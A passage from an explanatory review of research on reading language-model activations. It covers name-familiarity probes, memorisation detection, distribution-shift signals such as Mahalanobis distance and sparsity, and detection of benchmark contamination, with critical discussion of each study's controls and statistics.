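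The scores also do not confirm the original idea about memory, because Brzezinka counted a separation in either direction as a success. The AUROC could be high even if famous names produced the less concentrated activity.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

The last column of the table shows that a model can recognise a name without reliably describing the person correctly. The smallest model's activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but there was no famous athlete it described correctly in all five attempts. It often identified the person but added a false achievement. Another language model graded the answers harshly and penalised some that had merely been cut short. Under a more lenient standard, the four models got 6, 16, 24 and 33 of the 42 athletes right.

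Brzezinka then looked only at the famous athletes and asked whether activations could separate those the model described correctly from those it got wrong. In the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, the spread of activity scored between 0.68 and 0.78, and the probe between 0.58 and 0.93. With so few athletes and so many layers to choose from, scores above 0.7 can easily arise by chance. The 0.93 came from the largest model, which described nine athletes wrongly and 33 correctly, and Brzezinka treats it as only suggestive.

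Ferrando and colleagues also found errors harder to detect than unknown names. They needed a different feature to detect errors, one that responds to text about things being unknown or undisclosed. Its activation just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

Comparing several answers to the same question may work better. Brzezinka measured how much the meaning of five answers varied, and that variation predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But the test included obscure and invented athletes, so its task differed from separating right from wrong answers about famous ones.

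The Bielik models also made little use of the signal in their activations. In 2,520 responses about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, they declined to answer only twice. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged them from declining, but the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 often declined under the same instruction. It did so all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the obscure ones, compared with 7 of the famous ones.

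### Popularity, language and refusals

A companion study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), covered the range between famous and invented names. It used 1,200 real Polish names, divided into ten levels of popularity by their page views on Polish Wikipedia, and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka trained probes in twelve models to separate the most popular names from the invented ones, then used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the probes' scores rose with popularity among the real names. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

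The correlations were 0.35 to 0.57 in the Bielik models and 0.28 to 0.36 in PLLuM, another Polish family. They were at most 0.11 in Gemma 4 and the Chinese family Qwen3, which are not specialised in Polish. Size seemed to matter less, since the correlation in Qwen3 stayed near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion weights.

Model families differ in many ways, so comparing the same model before and after further training is more informative. Two of the PLLuM models are general-purpose models trained further on Polish text. After that training, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. We would expect this if the score partly reflects how much a model has read about each name.

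Across this wider range of names, the largest Bielik model's share of correct answers rose from 6% for the least popular names to 68% for the most popular. Its probe separated names the model mostly got wrong from those it mostly got right with an AUROC of 0.76, and the probe's score still helped to predict errors after Brzezinka accounted for popularity. Familiarity therefore seems to be a rough guide to reliability across names in general, though it was a poor one among the famous athletes.

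Brzezinka also replaced the Polish question with an English one but kept the name the same. Probes trained in one language kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC in the other when tested on names from their training data. On new names, they kept 98% to 100% in the Bielik models and only 74% to 93% in the Gemma 4 models.

The probes could have used the spelling of the names as a shortcut. A classifier given only sequences of letters separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.79. Probes in the largest model of each family scored higher, at 0.86 to 0.93, so spelling alone does not explain their success.

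In the companion study, Brzezinka also intervened on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the only one of the largest models that ever declined to answer. He took the difference between the average activations for famous athletes and for unfamiliar ones, and added or subtracted it at one layer. Shifting the activations for famous athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Shifting those for obscure and invented athletes towards "familiar" cut refusals from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about. Random directions of the same size produced no refusals, though at high strengths they reduced the output to nonsense.

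Like Ferrando and colleagues' steering, this experiment shows that the direction can control refusals. It doesn't establish how the model normally decides whether to answer, because Brzezinka changed the activations at every token, including those of the answer, and tested the direction on the same athletes used to find it.

### Memorised phrases

Familiarity with a passage can mean that the model saw the text in training or that it can recite the text. Most studies of activations have examined recitation.

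An early example is *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-2 and BERT, two older families of language model. Idioms are useful because their last word is often hard to guess unless you know the phrase. Someone new to "crying over spilt milk" might expect it to end in "water" or "wine". The team removed idioms that were very short or whose ending a model could guess from part of the phrase, which left 814, and counted an idiom as memorised if the model predicted its last word correctly.

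The team used the logit lens to track the predicted word through the layers. For memorised idioms, the word first reached the top rank while its probability was still low, then its probability rose steeply in the later layers to an average of over 0.6. For other idioms and ordinary Wikipedia text, the two stages were less distinct and the final probability was about 0.2. Simple classifiers using the word's rank and probability at each layer identified memorised idioms with 77% to 85% accuracy.

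Haviv and colleagues then switched off most of the MLP's contribution in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. This often changed the predicted word in early layers but rarely in late ones, which suggests that the early layers retrieve the word and the later layers raise its probability.

However, the model completed one group of idioms correctly and not the other, so its confidence probably differed between them too. It may also have seen many of the idioms it failed to complete. The pattern is therefore better evidence of successful recall than of exposure.

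### Memorised passages and a single neuron

Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied longer passages in Pythia 1B, a small open model. Slonski collected 100 texts that the model could predict with great confidence, including famous speeches, Bible passages and licences, and paired each with a text of similar style and length that the model had not memorised, such as a less famous speech. Without this matching, a detector could succeed by recognising speeches and scripture rather than memorisation.

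Slonski labelled 10,000 tokens from these texts, half memorised and half not, and compared every neuron's activations on the two groups using Cohen's d:

d = (average for group 1 − average for group 2) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how much activations vary within the groups. If a neuron averages −4 on memorised tokens and 0 on the others, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, the size of d is 2. Slonski treated a size of 1 or more as an effective separation, but groups with a d of 1 still overlap a good deal. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold classifies only 69% of tokens correctly when d is 1, and d must be about 4.7 to reach 99%.

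One neuron in the MLP of layer 10 reached 99%. Slonski picked it from thousands for how well it separated these same tokens, which biases the score upward. The tokens also came from only about 200 texts, so they amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent tests.

Slonski next needed many more labels to train a probe on much more text. To get them, Slonski ran the model on about 400 million tokens and used another neuron in the same layer to label stretches of text as memorised or not. Probes trained on two million of these tokens reached 99.9% accuracy.

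This figure partly measures how well the probes agree with that neuron. A probe that copied the neuron perfectly would score 100%, even on text that the neuron labelled wrongly. Slonski inspected 1,000 sequences that the probe classified as memorised although the model predicted them poorly. Most were memorised templates with a few changed details, but 18% were standard disclaimers or phrases such as "Click here to...", which Slonski did not consider truly memorised. The neurons that separated the original groups had made the same errors.

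The probes also scored close to 100% on a hand-selected set of matched texts. This is better evidence, but it is not fully independent if the set included the texts Slonski used to find the neurons.

Other tests show that the probe responds to context as well as to the passage itself. On a scale from 0 to 100, unmemorised speeches normally scored 0 at the last layer. When Slonski put five memorised speeches before an unmemorised one, its opening words scored 25, although the model's predictions hardly changed. Memorised speeches normally scored 99, but the score fell to 47 when a speech followed five versions of itself reworded with synonyms, apparently because the model had begun copying from the prompt.

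Slonski also used the probe's direction to suppress recall. In Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, the model normally predicts "nation" after "one day live in a" with near certainty. After the intervention, its top prediction was "house", at 22%. The model's predictions on memorised texts became about as poor as those on unmemorised texts, which barely changed. Slonski had searched for intervention strengths that would produce this result, but the search could only succeed if recall was at least partly separable from the rest of the model's processing.

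None of this shows whether the unmemorised speeches were in the training data. Pythia may have been trained on many of them without being able to recite them.

### Earlier and later training

To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers need to control what the model is trained on. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, did this by giving 16,000 famous people made-up aliases, either random strings such as "sjdhf" or phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse". They divided the aliases into six groups and trained Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about one group after another.

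Because the aliases were random, nobody could tell from the text alone which of the six groups an alias belonged to. The main difference between the groups was when their aliases appeared in the model's training, whereas famous and obscure athletes differ in many ways besides how often they appear in training data.

After training, the team asked the model a new kind of question about each alias, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded the activations. The six groups' average activations lay along a single direction, in the order the model had trained on them. A linear probe separated the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy on aliases held out of its training data. With the more natural phrases, accuracy was about 80%. Accuracy was 50%, the same as chance, for a model without the extra training, for a model trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, and when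 the team shuffled the labels.

The direction also separated aliases the model had met from those it had not. When the team trained the model on one group again, that group moved to the "most recent" end. More training on a group also moved it toward that end, so the signal combines recency with the amount of exposure. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the known-name features Ferrando's team found may reflect this richer signal, or that both may reflect some form of confidence. To test simple versions of the confidence explanation, they matched the groups on activation size or on how confident the model's predictions were, which made little difference at most token positions.

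After 30 further rounds of training on all six groups mixed together, a probe could still separate the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. In a version with two training stages, the team also taught the model to name the stage in which it had seen an alias, and it was right for 80% of the aliases left out of that extra training.

But probes recognised an alias much more easily than a particular question about it. In another experiment, every alias appeared in both stages, with different questions in each. Probes were only about 60% accurate at identifying which stage a question came from, and this weaker signal disappeared after mixed training. In the main experiments, the model was trained on four questions containing each alias, five times each, which is far more exposure than a test question gets if it appears once in a large training set.

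## What changes inside a model when the input is unlike its training data?

The aliases and obscure athletes were unfamiliar items in otherwise ordinary questions. An input can also differ in kind from the training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a network that has only learned to classify animals and vehicles. Researchers call this distribution shift, and they looked for signs of it in image classifiers before they studied it in language models.

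### Distance from the training data

One long-established approach treats activations as points in space. The training examples form a cloud of points, and an input is suspect if its activation lies far from that cloud. Ordinary distance is a poor guide because the cloud is usually wider in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance, a statistical measure from the 1930s, allows for this:

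D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the new activation and μ is the average training activation. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose each activation has two numbers that tend to rise and fall together, so the training examples form a long, thin ellipse centred on (0, 0). Their standard deviation is 3 along the ellipse's length and 1 across it. The points (3, 3) and (3, −3) are both 4.24 from the centre. But (3, 3) lies along the ellipse's length, so its Mahalanobis distance is 4.24 / 3 = 1.41, which is unremarkable. The point (3, −3) lies across the ellipse, so its Mahalanobis distance is 4.24 / 1 = 4.24, and few training examples would be that far out.

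Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this idea to image classifiers. They fitted a cloud to the activations for each category and measured how far each new image fell from the nearest cloud. In a network trained to classify animals and vehicles, this distance separated images of those categories from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the network's confidence in its answer. Combining distances from several layers and slightly adjusting each image beforehand raised the AUROC to 0.991.

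The formula works best when the cloud is shaped like a bell curve, but Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the overall size of activations often varies too much for that. Rescaling every activation to the same length improved detection across 44 image models. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. For an activation with 4,000 numbers, it has about eight million distinct entries, and *Igeood* (2022) notes that researchers often have to use an approximate inverse because an exact one does not exist.

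The distance also tends to miss inputs that are close in meaning to the training data. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposes subtracting the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the categories, which helps. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment to the formula can solve the problem. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance separated dogs from the training categories with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its activations for the two overlapped.

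### Distance in language models

Researchers rarely have a language model's full training data, so they measure an input's distance from a smaller reference set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), for example, measures the distance from a set of trusted examples at each layer. An input far from such a set may still resemble text that appeared many times in the training data.

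Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested these detectors on text, mainly using the small model Qwen3-0.6B. One detector separated spam from normal text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. The AUROC fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length, so the detector had apparently been responding mostly to length.

Saghir's own measure was a Mahalanobis distance based on nine features of how activations change from layer to layer. It still worked on spam after length matching, with an AUROC of 0.848. But on hate speech it scored 0.444, which means it rated normal tweets as more unusual than hateful ones more often than not. The features did contain useful information, since a linear classifier trained on them with labelled examples of hate speech and toxic chat scored 0.644.

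Distance from the average normal input can rank inputs backwards when the unusual ones are more tightly clustered than the normal ones. Suppose two normal inputs lie at −4 and 4 on a line, and two hateful ones lie at 1 and 3. The normal inputs average 0 and the hateful ones average 2, but each hateful input is closer to 0 than either normal one. Saghir found this pattern in the hate speech data and again with ironic tweets, where the AUROC was 0.435. In ten other evaluations, the distance beat chance in five and gave unclear results in the rest.

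### Harder inputs and sparser activations

In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of distribution shift that needs no reference set. They examined whether the last hidden state (the residual stream at the final token after the last layer) is sparse, meaning a few of its numbers dominate the rest, or dense, meaning its activity is spread more evenly.

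Their main measure is the share of the total squared activity that comes from the largest 5% or 10% of the numbers. For example, the squares of the four-number activations (3, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 1, 1) both add up to 10, but the largest quarter of the numbers supplies 90% of the total in the first and 40% in the second. The team also used the average absolute size of the numbers, counting a lower average as sparser. Here the averages are 1.0 and 1.5. This measure is less reliable because it depends on scale. The activation (6, 2, 0, 0) is just as concentrated as (3, 1, 0, 0), but its average is twice as high.

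The team tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 1 and about 70 billion weights, and varied the input in four main ways:

- They compared mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty.
- They took multiple-choice questions with ten options and added five or ten more wrong ones.
- They gave the model a passage that contradicted what it had learned, such as a statement that an equation shows the equality of 9 expressions.
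- They kept a question the same but placed it after longer background texts, from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

In each case, the harder version generally produced a sparser last hidden state. With longer texts, the difference appeared only in the final layers, while the middle layers hardly changed.

The effects were often small. In Qwen2.5-3B, contradictory passages raised the share of activity in the top 5% of activation values by 1.1 percentage points. This difference was highly statistically significant, but that does not mean it is large enough to classify individual inputs.

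One result looks much stronger, but it compares whole difficulty levels, and averaging removes most of the variation between problems. It is a correlation of −0.915 in Qwen2.5-7B between accuracy on the mathematics problems and the share of activity in the top 10%. On a larger collection of mathematics problems, the correlation between difficulty and the top-5% share was 0.13 in a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.27 in a 1.5-billion one, so difficulty accounted for about 2% and 7% of the variation. At layer 8 of the smaller model, the correlation was slightly negative.

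### Does training make familiar inputs denser?

Jin and colleagues suggest that a model learns to spread its activity widely when it processes material it has mastered, but not when it processes unfamiliar inputs. To investigate, they trained models from scratch on invented facts about invented entities. Some facts followed from others by rules, much as "A is C's grandparent" follows from "A is B's parent" and "B is C's parent".

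This is the part of the study where the team controlled exactly what the models had seen. They tested each model on facts from its training data and on two groups of new facts that it could deduce. One group needed rules of at least three steps and the other needed only one or two. Surprisingly, the short-rule facts were harder, because a question of that kind often had several valid answers. The expected pattern appeared clearly only in the largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights. The table gives the share of its activity in the top 5% of numbers:

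| Training steps | Facts in the training data | New facts, longer rules | New facts, shorter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 30.28% | 30.54% | 30.84% |
| 2,000 | 30.00% | 30.23% | 30.55% |
| 2,500 | 29.60% | 29.75% | 30.11% |
| Accuracy at 2,500 steps | 81% | 63% | 38% |

The new facts produced sparser activity, but the largest gap in any row is about half a percentage point. In every row, the gap between the two groups of new facts is larger than the gap between the trained facts and the easier new ones. The model had seen neither group of new facts, so exposure can't explain that larger gap, but difficulty or the number of valid answers might.

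The changes over time are also hard to reconcile with a special effect of familiarity, because training made the activity denser by about the same amount for trained and new facts. Between 1,500 and 2,500 steps, the share fell by 0.68 points for the trained facts and by 0.79 and 0.73 points for the two groups of new ones. Jin and colleagues could reply that the model was becoming familiar with the general pattern of the facts, but then density would not show which particular facts it was trained on.

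They also give a mathematical argument for why activity should become sparser and then denser during training, as it did in this experiment. In their argument, weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's weights, first shrinks its activations too. Later, the need to correct examples that remain difficult makes the activations grow again. But they trained these models without weight decay, so the argument doesn't directly explain their results. It also covers only the average over all training examples, and doesn't predict whether unfamiliar inputs will produce sparser activity than familiar ones.

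### Difficulty, length and unfamiliarity

Jin and colleagues treat a harder input as one that is further from the training data. That is often reasonable, but a famous competition problem may appear many times in the training data and still be hard for a model, while a sum such as 4,817 + 2,946 may be new to it and easy. A distance measure can also build in this assumption. *LPDS* (2026), a test of how models perform on harder versions of a problem, measures distance from versions that the model answered correctly, so a large distance may partly reflect difficulty.

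Most of the manipulations in the sparsity study change several things at once. Extra answer options make a question harder, longer and more unusual in format. Longer background texts also add distracting material. The contradictory passages are better controlled for length, because the team changed only a word or phrase, but a conflict between a passage and the model's stored knowledge is different from a lack of exposure during training.

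One smaller experiment separates length from the rest. The team asked Qwen2.5-1.5B what colour mangoes are on the inside, and put different text before the question:

| Text before the question | Share of activity in the top 5% of numbers |
|---|---|
| A true sentence about the colour of bananas | 57.2% |
| A true sentence about the capital of Canada | 58.2% |
| A false sentence about the colour of bananas | 59.8% |
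| The single word "Promotion" | 76.0% |

The shortest prompt produced by far the sparsest activity, so greater length cannot fully explain the sparsity. A stray word also seems unlikely to make the question much harder. This is probably the study's best evidence that strangeness itself makes activity sparser, although very short prompts might affect the last hidden state in some other way.

Sparsity may instead reflect the answer the model is about to give. The model's output is computed directly from the last hidden state, so the activity there may depend on which tokens are likely to come next and how close their probabilities are. Adding answer options changes both. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, researchers would need to choose the training problems at random and compare cases where the model is equally confident.

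For some purposes it doesn't matter whether sparsity reflects difficulty or unfamiliarity. Jin and colleagues used it to estimate how difficult questions were, then chose worked examples for a prompt that matched the difficulty of the new question. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.2% with an established way of choosing examples. The difference is seven problems, which could easily be chance.

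### Does the model's activity collapse?

Popular accounts describe the finding much more dramatically. *When AI Gets Stumped* (gentic.news, 2026), an AI-generated article, claims that models' "brains" shut down on hard questions and that models appear to give up on sophisticated processing, whereas people's brains usually become more active.

Most of the measured changes were modest and appeared near the end of the network rather than throughout it, so the measurements do not support this description. A sparser activation also does not necessarily contain less total activity. For example, (3, 1, 0, 0) is sparser than (2, 2, 1, 1), but the two have the same Euclidean norm. Sparser activations do not mean that the model did less computation, either.

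The contrast with people is also weaker than it looks. Brain scans usually show more frontal activity when adults solve unpractised sums than when they solve practised ones. But a voxel's reading could rise whether the activity was concentrated in a few cells or spread across all of them. Jin and colleagues instead measured how evenly activity was spread across the individual numbers in one layer of a model. The brain studies also compared practised problems with new ones of the same kind, whereas most of the model experiments made the input harder.

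Researchers disagree about whether familiar input makes a model's activity sparser or more spread out. Brzezinka's Bielik study began from the idea that recalling a memory would concentrate activity in a few neurons, while Jin and colleagues associate familiar material with more spread-out activity. Both could be right, since they examined different parts of the network. Researchers therefore need to check what sparse activation indicates in a particular model and layer before treating it as a sign of recall or novelty.

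## Can activations reveal that a test question was in the training data?

People compare language models largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect recall rather than ability. *MemLens* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Adding reworded MMLU questions to Llama 2's training data raised its accuracy from around 50% to nearly 89%, almost matching GPT-4.

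Contamination is hard to recognise from scores alone, and it doesn't always raise them, because a model can store a question without using it to answer. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses GSM1k, a set of 1,000 school mathematics problems that another team commissioned to match the older benchmark GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading ones showed little or no gap. A gap could mean that a model had memorised the old problems or adapted to their style, or that the new ones were slightly harder. Activations could help to separate these explanations if they showed which problems were in the model's training data.

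### Text search and likelihood tests

The obvious way to find contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words from the benchmark. But most developers don't publish their training data, and this method misses paraphrased or translated questions. Such a search would probably have missed much of the contamination in the Llama 2 experiment.

Likelihood tests need only the probabilities that a model assigns to a text. The simplest version treats an unusually predictable text as one that was probably in the training data, but some text is predictable to any model. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a refinement called Min-K% Prob, which averages the log probabilities of only the least likely K% of tokens. In a 50-token passage with K set to 20, those are the ten least likely tokens. Unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model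 assigns very low probability, so a high average suggests that the passage was in the training data.

Likelihood tests do badly in fair comparisons. Braun cites a study by Duan and colleagues of Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. In that study, the tests barely beat chance at separating passages in the training data from passages the Pile's creators had held back. The models had trained on most passages only about once, and many held-back passages closely resembled training text.

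Another test, by Oren and colleagues, compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in shuffled orders. If the published order gets a higher probability, the model was very likely trained on the file. This test works without access to activations, but it can't detect questions that entered the training data one at a time.

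### Following the answer through the layers

He and colleagues looked for signs of contamination in how a model arrives at a numerical answer. They released their method in September 2025 as MemLens and later renamed it LogitTrace. It has five steps:

1. Give the model a mathematics problem followed by the word "Answer:", and record the residual stream at every layer at the point where the answer would begin.
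2. Apply the logit lens at each layer, keep only the tokens for the digits 0 to 9, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. Calculate the highest of the ten probabilities and their entropy, which measures how spread out they are.
4. Record how much each of these 12 numbers has changed since the previous layer, which gives 24 numbers, or channels, per layer.
5. Give the 24 channels to a small convolutional network, which slides short filters along the layers and learns to label each problem "contaminated" or "clean".

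The entropy is

H = −(p₀ log p₀ + p₁ log p₁ + … + p₉ log p₉)

Suppose that at one layer the digit 7 has a probability of 0.7 and three other digits have 0.1 each. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.94. If the next layer gives 0.9 to the 7 and 0.1 to one other digit, the entropy falls to 0.33. The channels for change would record a rise of 0.2 in the highest probability and a fall of 0.61 in entropy. For comparison, ten equally likely digits have an entropy of 2.30.

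The team let the network learn the pattern because they had first expected a model to settle on a memorised answer in its early layers, and several digits often remained candidates instead. On average, one digit did become dominant earlier in contaminated problems. But for Qwen2.5-7B, the network's F1 score, which combines the share of contaminated problems it finds with the share of the problems it flags that are contaminated, was only 68.7% using the first third of the layers, compared with 95.2% using all of them.

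For the Qwen models, the contaminated problems came from MATH-500 and from the 1983 to 2024 papers of the AIME, an American school competition. The team kept only problems for which the model produced exactly the right answer. The clean problems came from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench, which the team describes as newer than the models. The team also counted MATH-500 as clean for Llama. This is questionable because MATH-500 is a subset of a collection published in 2021, three years before that model.

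The team also had another model reword the problems and translate them into French, without changing any numbers. The table shows the percentage of problems that the detector labelled contaminated:

| Model | Original: contaminated | Original: clean | Reworded: contaminated | Reworded: clean | French: contaminated | French: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 5.6 | 63.1 | 2.2 | 20.0 | 1.5 |
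| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.4 | 5.6 | 56.2 | 2.6 | 64.2 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 12.8 | 63.0 | 4.1 | 46.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5 | 14.8 | 93.1 | 13.1 | 78.1 | 10.1 |

Translation reduced detection in every model, but by very different amounts. The gap between contaminated and clean problems shrank from 90 to 18.5 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 72.7 to 68.0 in Qwen3-8B.

The results on the original wording are less impressive than they look because the team chose contaminated problems that Qwen2.5-7B answered exactly. The model gave the exact answer to only 11.6% of the clean problems, so checking whether its answer was right would have separated the two sets almost as well as LogitTrace did. The reworded problems are better evidence. Of the contaminated ones, the model answered only 16.7% exactly, yet LogitTrace flagged 63.1%, so it must respond to something besides correct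 answers.

### Old questions and new questions

Old and new test sets differ in date, topic and style as well as in whether a model has seen them, so a detector that tells them apart might not be detecting exposure. For example, an article about a 2023 event can't have been in a 2022 model's training data, but a reader could work that out from the article alone.

As Braun describes, Das, Zhang and Tramèr demonstrated the problem in 2024 by training "blind" classifiers, which see only the text, not the model. These classifiers scored highly on several widely used test sets for detecting training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* introduced one of these sets, WikiMIA, which compares Wikipedia text from before and after a model's training. Braun repeated the check on WikiMIA with a different text classifier that was right about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for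 guessing. A high score on WikiMIA therefore doesn't show that a method has detected anything about the model's training.

LogitTrace's data has the same weakness. The contaminated and clean problems come from different years and mostly from different collections. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, while some answers to Minerva Math's university science problems are formulas. A detector that tracks the probabilities of digits could use that difference to separate the two sets, even in a model that had seen none of the problems. He et al. compared LogitTrace with four other detectors, but all four query the model, so the comparison doesn't show how well the text alone would separate the sets.

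The same doubt applies to their test on the mathematics questions in MMLU. A detector trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B labelled 94.9% of these questions as resembling contaminated ones, and the model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on those than on the rest. The team suggests that much of the model's success may come from recall, but a detector that responded to the model's confidence or to how easy the question was would produce the same result.

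### Adding questions to a model

This objection mostly doesn't apply to their injection test, because the test compares the same problems before and after training. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on clean problems for 32 passes using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. They repeated the training with progressively larger matrices, which gave the model more capacity to memorise. The detector, its threshold and the test problems stayed the same throughout.

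| Added weights | Problems answered exactly | Problems labelled contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| 20 million | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| 80 million | 52.2% | 29.7% |
| 340 million | 69.8% | 39.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 78.5% | 45.1% |

The text of the problems didn't change, so differences in date, topic or style can't explain the rise from 2.2% to 45.1%. This is much better evidence than the comparison between old and new problems.

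After 32 passes, the model was giving the exact answer to 78.5% of the problems, but the detector still missed over half of the full set. The rise in alarms also may not be specific to the training problems, because training repeatedly on a small set of mathematics problems could make a model commit to a digit earlier on any such problem. To test this, the team would need to train a second copy on different problems and check whether alarms also rose on the original ones. They mention that one digit could dominate early even when it was wrong, which we would expect if the detector were partly measuring decisiveness.

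He et al. originally wrote in their abstract that their results provide "strong evidence" of genuine memorisation. They claim less in the later version, where they acknowledge that the models' real training data is unknown and describe the detector's output as diagnostic evidence, not proof that a problem was in that data.

### An earlier probe and contaminated models

Before LogitTrace, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, trained a linear probe to detect from a model's activations whether it had seen a text. They had no examples that a model was known to have seen, so they made some. They collected texts newer than the model, or had ChatGPT write similar ones, and trained a copy of the model on a random half. They then trained the probe to separate the two halves using the copy's activations, and applied it to the original model.

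The random choice was a good control, because the two halves should not have differed in style or topic. But the main tests of the finished probe used two datasets whose halves did differ, WikiMIA and ArxivMIA. ArxivMIA compares abstracts of older scientific papers with abstracts of newer ones. According to Braun's summary, the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA with one Pythia model, compared with 0.655 for the best rival method. On ArxivMIA, with a larger model, the figures were 0.603 and 0.559.

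Liu and colleagues also tested their probe on models that Oren's team had deliberately contaminated by adding some of a benchmark's questions to the training data and leaving out others. Because both groups of questions came from the same benchmark, they did not differ in date. The probe's AUROC was 0.540 for medical questions that appeared once in the training data and 0.519 for common-sense questions that appeared twice. Six likelihood-based methods scored between 0.461 and 0.530.

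All of these scores are close to the 0.5 we would expect from guessing. A text that appears only once or twice in the training data may leave too faint a trace. The probe may also have learned the wrong signal, because the copy had just finished training on its examples, whereas the original model would have trained on any given text long before the end of its training.

### Fair comparisons

Braun set out to build a better test for contamination from activations. Its first requirement is that the two sets of questions be exchangeable, so that nobody could tell from the text alone which set a question came from. There are three main ways to arrange this:

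- A developer can divide a set of questions at random and train a model on one half. This is the only method that guarantees exchangeability.
- Someone can write a matching set of new questions, as with GSM1k. The match is never perfect, but a text classifier can show how close it is.
- A researcher can compare a model's training text with text that the collection's creators held back at random. The Pile allows this, although some kinds of text in it may have drifted over time.

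Most benchmarks have no such matching set, so the test can't yet be used to audit them. Braun recommends that benchmark creators hold back a random share of the questions at the start.

The second requirement is to read the activations before the model processes the answer. Contamination raises the share of questions a model gets right. A probe that reads activations from the answer itself may detect that the model gives the correct answer a high probability, which repeats what the score already showed. LogitTrace reads the activations before any answer is written, but its 24 channels describe which answer the model favours, so it doesn't fully avoid this problem.

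The third part of the method deals with differences between layers. A probe may separate two sets of questions better in the middle of a network than at the start, which might look like a sign of memory. But later layers can also make ordinary differences in wording easier to read. Braun therefore measures a placebo baseline. The reference questions, which the model has presumably never seen, are divided into two groups that differ in some surface feature of the text. A probe's accuracy at separating these groups shows how differences in wording alone vary from layer to layer. The final measure is

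T = w₁(A₁ − P₁) + w₂(A₂ − P₂) + …

where A is the probe's accuracy on the real comparison at each layer, P is its accuracy on the placebo, and the weights w add up to zero.

Suppose we use three layers with weights of −1, 0 and 1. If the probe's accuracy on the real comparison is 52%, 55% and 58%, it rises by 6 points from the first layer to the last. If its accuracy on the placebo is 52%, 54% and 56%, then 4 of those points could come from wording, which leaves T at 2 points. To judge whether that is more than chance, Braun shuffles the labels many times and retrains the probe each time. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a result at least as large.

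In simulated data where differences in wording became easier to read in later layers, a version of the test without the baseline reported contamination in up to 72% of cases where there was none. With the baseline, it did so in 5% of them, the rate the test was designed to have.

### Results on real models

Braun ran six audits on two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million weights. Four compared training and held-back text from the Pile, using either Wikipedia articles or GitHub code. A text classifier could not tell these sets apart, and none of the four audits found a familiarity signal (p-values between 0.94 and 1.00). The other two audits, which used WikiMIA, gave positive results, but these were inconclusive under the protocol because the sets were so easy to tell apart from the text alone.

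A further experiment used another of the models Oren's team had contaminated, this one with 1.4 billion weights. Its training data included randomly chosen questions from PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. Each chosen question appeared 7 times in one version's training data and 50 times in the other's. Because the questions were chosen at random, the remaining ones formed an exactly exchangeable comparison set.

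| Copies of each question in training | Text given to the model | Original p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record, about 44 words | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only, about 7 words | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

One of the original p-values, 0.0075, would normally count as a clear detection, but it came from the model that had seen each question 7 times, and there was no such result after 50 exposures. The effect also reversed when the 7-exposure model received only the question.

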